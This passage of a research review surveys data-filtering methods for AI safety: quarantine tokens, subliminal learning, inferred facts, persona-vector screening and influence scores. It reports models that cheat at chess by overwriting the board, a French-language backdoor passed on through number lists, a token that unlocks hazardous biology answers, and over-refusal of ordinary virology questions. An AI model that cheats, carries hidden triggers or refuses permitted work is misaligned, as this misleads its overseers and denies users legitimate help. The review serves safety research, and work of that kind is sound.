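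Simple inoculation prompting led to risky advice less often than the quarantine method did, and to about as little other bad behaviour. The quarantine method also failed on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion. More midtraining text didn't reliably help. The best amount was 300 million tokens, and with 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice was 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that so many examples make the bad behaviour itself more prominent to the model than the condition attached to it.

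The experiment provides some evidence that models can still learn harmless features from marked examples. In some versions of the harmful conversations, the responses were in German or Shakespearean English, and the models carried these styles over to prompts without the token. But the models probably knew the styles already, and learning a new skill from marked data could be harder.

Every harmful conversation carried the token, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of leaving some unmarked. The researchers acknowledge that developers may not know which stage of training contains the bad data. Harmful advice in an unmarked stage would shape the model's ordinary behaviour, because no token would connect it to quarantine mode.

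### What a model loses without bad examples

Filtering out every bad example can make it harder for a model to recognise bad behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The researchers treated the whole forum as toxic, so they needed no labels for individual posts.

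Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default but also got steadily better at detecting toxicity. The researchers then steered the models during generation by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from a direction associated with toxicity. With steering, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on clean text alone, but toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan text became too high.

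Li and colleagues explain this with a measure of how much a feature overlaps with others inside the network:

entanglement of feature i = largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1 in the model's activations. A value near 0 means a developer can change the feature without affecting others, and a value near 1 means another feature uses almost the same direction. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, rare features were the most entangled, and entanglement fell sharply when the training data contained more examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the training data, suppressing it may therefore damage unrelated abilities.

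In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) found something similar for refusals. They continued training a 14-billion-parameter model on WMDP's biology papers, with a special token before the sentences that scored as most hazardous. They then trained it to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. Without the token, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, and it wrongly refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions. A model trained only to refuse the hazardous questions wrongly refused 97 of the 166.

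To test whether knowledge of the answers caused the difference, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge generally refused more selectively, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). The threshold for marking sentences also mattered, because setting it too low puts the token on harmless sentences and makes the model refuse harmless questions too, while setting it too high leaves hazardous sentences unmarked.

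This need not contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that a token-filtered model learned to refuse health questions more easily than an unfiltered one. Separating hazardous virology from ordinary virology requires a finer distinction than separating medicine from everything else, and their small filtered models also did badly at distinctions within medicine.

Whether a developer should keep bad examples therefore depends on whether the model is supposed to lack a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. The ability to recognise an insult or a rigged test does little harm and helps a model avoid producing one, but instructions for a weapon are dangerous in themselves. Lee and colleagues assume that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's own service, which never supplies the token. Anyone who downloaded the parameters could add the token and ask for the dangerous information.

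## What can a model learn from data that no label would flag?

Suppose a developer had perfect content labels and removed every document that contains dangerous knowledge. The model could still build a dangerous ability from the harmless text that remains.

Protein models come close to this ideal case because public databases already record which proteins come from viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed those proteins, the loss in performance varied widely between virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model may have learned enough about influenza from other proteins, or the unfiltered model may have known little about it. Either way, accurate labels weren't enough to predict how much ability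 the filter would remove.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud, who also led the work on gradient routing, reported the effect with other researchers in 2025. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the procedure has four steps:

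1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although a content filter would find nothing to remove from the lists.

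The effect is strong only when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two students on the same million lists, written by a Qwen model. The student built from that Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while one built from a Llama model did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

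A likely reason is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same parameters can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a model with different parameters, a change that fits the numbers need not affect its preferences about animals.

The condition isn't absolute, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned many small student models and counted those that had a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student. The control students' teacher had no preference.

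| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Number lists can also transmit more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for others. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Students trained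 on only the numbers needed 50 times as many lists to learn the French backdoor, and their rate reached at most 17%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters instead of a small LoRA correction, and usually weakened when they changed the opening instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all 160 million parameters of a model.

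For a developer, the main risk is training a new model on text from an older model built on the same base model. Text from unrelated models should pose much less risk. Dubiński and colleagues don't establish how strong the effect would be in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

### Facts that no document states

A developer can delete every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can combine such clues. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between the coded city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on the globe, though a single distance fits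 many places.

The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time, without distances in the prompt or written reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred, giving the correct local food a 57% probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, so the fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training. A labeller that read the training data one document at a time would have nothing to flag.

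GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested. Both are far behind current models, so the results probably understate what a model could infer today.

Later work has found related effects in behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it lived in that century. Descriptions can have similar effects. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model that had read about a fictional German-speaking chatbot answered in German when asked to play that chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective ways for models to deceive or sabotage, which a filter for only examples of bad behaviour would miss.

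None of these experiments shows a model reconstructing a dangerous procedure from ordinary pretraining data. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of statements about the same few cities, each always called by the same name, whereas real clues would be scattered among irrelevant text. They thought models at the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that matter for safety.

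Research on grammar comes closer to pretraining, but its results conflict. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The models still learned the pattern from related phrases. Another study inserted invented words into the data, and its models did not learn from the indirect examples.

If models can learn dangerous facts this way, better labels would help little. Treutlein and colleagues cite descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as text that could contain clues to such facts. Removing all of these descriptions would also remove much of ordinary biology.

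### Screening data with a model's internal activity

Another way to find harmful data is to look at how a model represents it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who filtered weapons text, showed in 2025 that these vectors can identify fine-tuning data that would give a model the trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the formula:

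score = v · (activity on the training response − activity on the model's own response)

Here v is the persona vector, and both responses answer the same prompt. A high score means training on the example would shift the model towards the trait. If the model already answers that way, the two terms nearly cancel, and training on the example would change little.

Kowal and colleagues tested the score on fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or wrong solutions to school maths problems. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how malicious it had become. The score worked well for medical advice and offensive opinions, which resemble the malice being measured. It was less reliable for the maths mistakes, and a simpler version that leaves out the model's own response sometimes failed completely. A content filter for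 malice would also be most likely to miss the maths mistakes.

The simpler version did best on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on the full set raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that seemed safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8.

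*DataShield* (2026) scored harmless-looking instruction data in a similar way, using a direction for compliance with requests. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made attacks on the model's safeguards succeed much more often. Leaving those examples out preserved the model's safety.

The developer still has to choose the traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screened data along eight trait directions and points out that such screening can't flag a problem nobody anticipated.

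### Scoring data by its effect

An influence score estimates how much a training example changes a chosen ability, whatever the example is about. Researchers could measure this exactly by retraining the model without the example, but they would need a separate training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients instead:

influence = (gradient of the test loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

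If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on the example also lowers it on the test. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and its inverse corrects for the curvature of the loss. H has one row and one column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it or, in the simplest methods, leave it out.

In an invented example that leaves out H, a model has two parameters and the gradient for a set of virology questions is (2, 1). A news story about a virus has gradient (1, −1) and scores 2 − 1 = 1, while a statistics exercise has gradient (1, 1) and scores 2 + 1 = 3. The exercise helps the model more with the virology questions, but a content label would flag only the news story.

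In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
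| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Every example was bad advice, so a perfect content label would have been the same for all of them. When the researchers mixed in good advice, WildGuard scored a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

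Even so, removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by only five points, because the remaining examples could teach the same behaviour. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, had as much effect as training on the full set. The most influential examples differed between models. Scores from one model partly worked for another, but each model's own scores worked best, so a developer can't fully reuse one model's labels for another.

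Other tests had mixed results. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Simple classifiers could match or beat influence methods at finding them. The influence methods did much worse when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests.

Finer labels seem to help. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier project to make a small model less toxic. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, partly because common words and odd tokens in harmless text had inflated the influence scores. After the scores were corrected, suppressing only 2% of tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues note that it is unknown whether this beats a low-compute token classifier like Rathi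 and Radford's once the compute needed to find the tokens is counted.

Sindlinger and colleagues checked what influential examples contain by training models with and without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or stated a chosen fact. The examples with the highest influence were usually relevant but didn't always contain the pattern or fact. Some of the examples that lacked it may be errors in the method. Others may have helped the model learn it, and a content label would miss those.

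### What influence scores cost

The gradient for one example has a number for every parameter. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that storing it takes 162 megabytes per example for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Storing the gradients for a corpus of 400 million documents would take about 65 petabytes. The paper's compressed version takes as little as 96 kilobytes per example, or 38 terabytes in total, but loses some accuracy.

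Computing the scores is slow too. Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the time to approximate H, and 57 seconds with the simple persona vector method. At those speeds, scoring 400 million documents would take almost 15 years with influence functions and about nine months with persona vectors, though a large developer could divide the work among many machines.

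*LoRIF* (2026) reports influence scores for a 70-billion-parameter model, but over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about a hundredth of the number of documents in that corpus. *STRIDE* (2026) covers pretraining data, but tested models of only up to 1.38 billion parameters. At that size, scores from TracIn, an established method, had a correlation of only 0.106 with the results of actual retraining.

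A developer also needs a good test of the dangerous ability and a model that already does fairly well on it. Matlin and colleagues warn that attribution is of limited use when accuracy is near chance. Small models, which take the least compute to analyse, often score near chance on tests of dangerous knowledge.

### When people disagree about the boundary

Content labels and influence scores both depend on someone deciding what counts as dangerous. Chen and colleagues note that general scientific knowledge can help both an attacker and a legitimate researcher, and they leave open how far a filter can separate the two uses.

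*CyberDualEval* (2026) measured how often three annotators agreed about cybersecurity risks when rating about 430 items on an ordered scale. Pairs of annotators chose the same rating in 52.5% of comparisons and were within one step of each other in 86.8%. Agreement was 0.65 on a measure that counts large differences more heavily, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about biology could be higher or lower.

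Clearer instructions would remove some of this disagreement, but people can understand a text equally well and still weigh its risks differently. If seven of ten experts call a document hazardous, asking a hundred more will give a better estimate of that share but won't produce a label they all accept. Suppose two experts each flag 100 documents, with 80 in common. A filter that copies the first expert perfectly has a recall of 80% by the second expert's labels. More training data can't remove this conflict, because a filter with 100% recall by both experts' labels must flag some documents that one of them considers harmless.

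Recall measured on clear-cut test documents does not reveal this problem. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' test were easy to separate by keyword, so they probably included few borderline cases, where the developer has to decide how much expert concern justifies removing a document.
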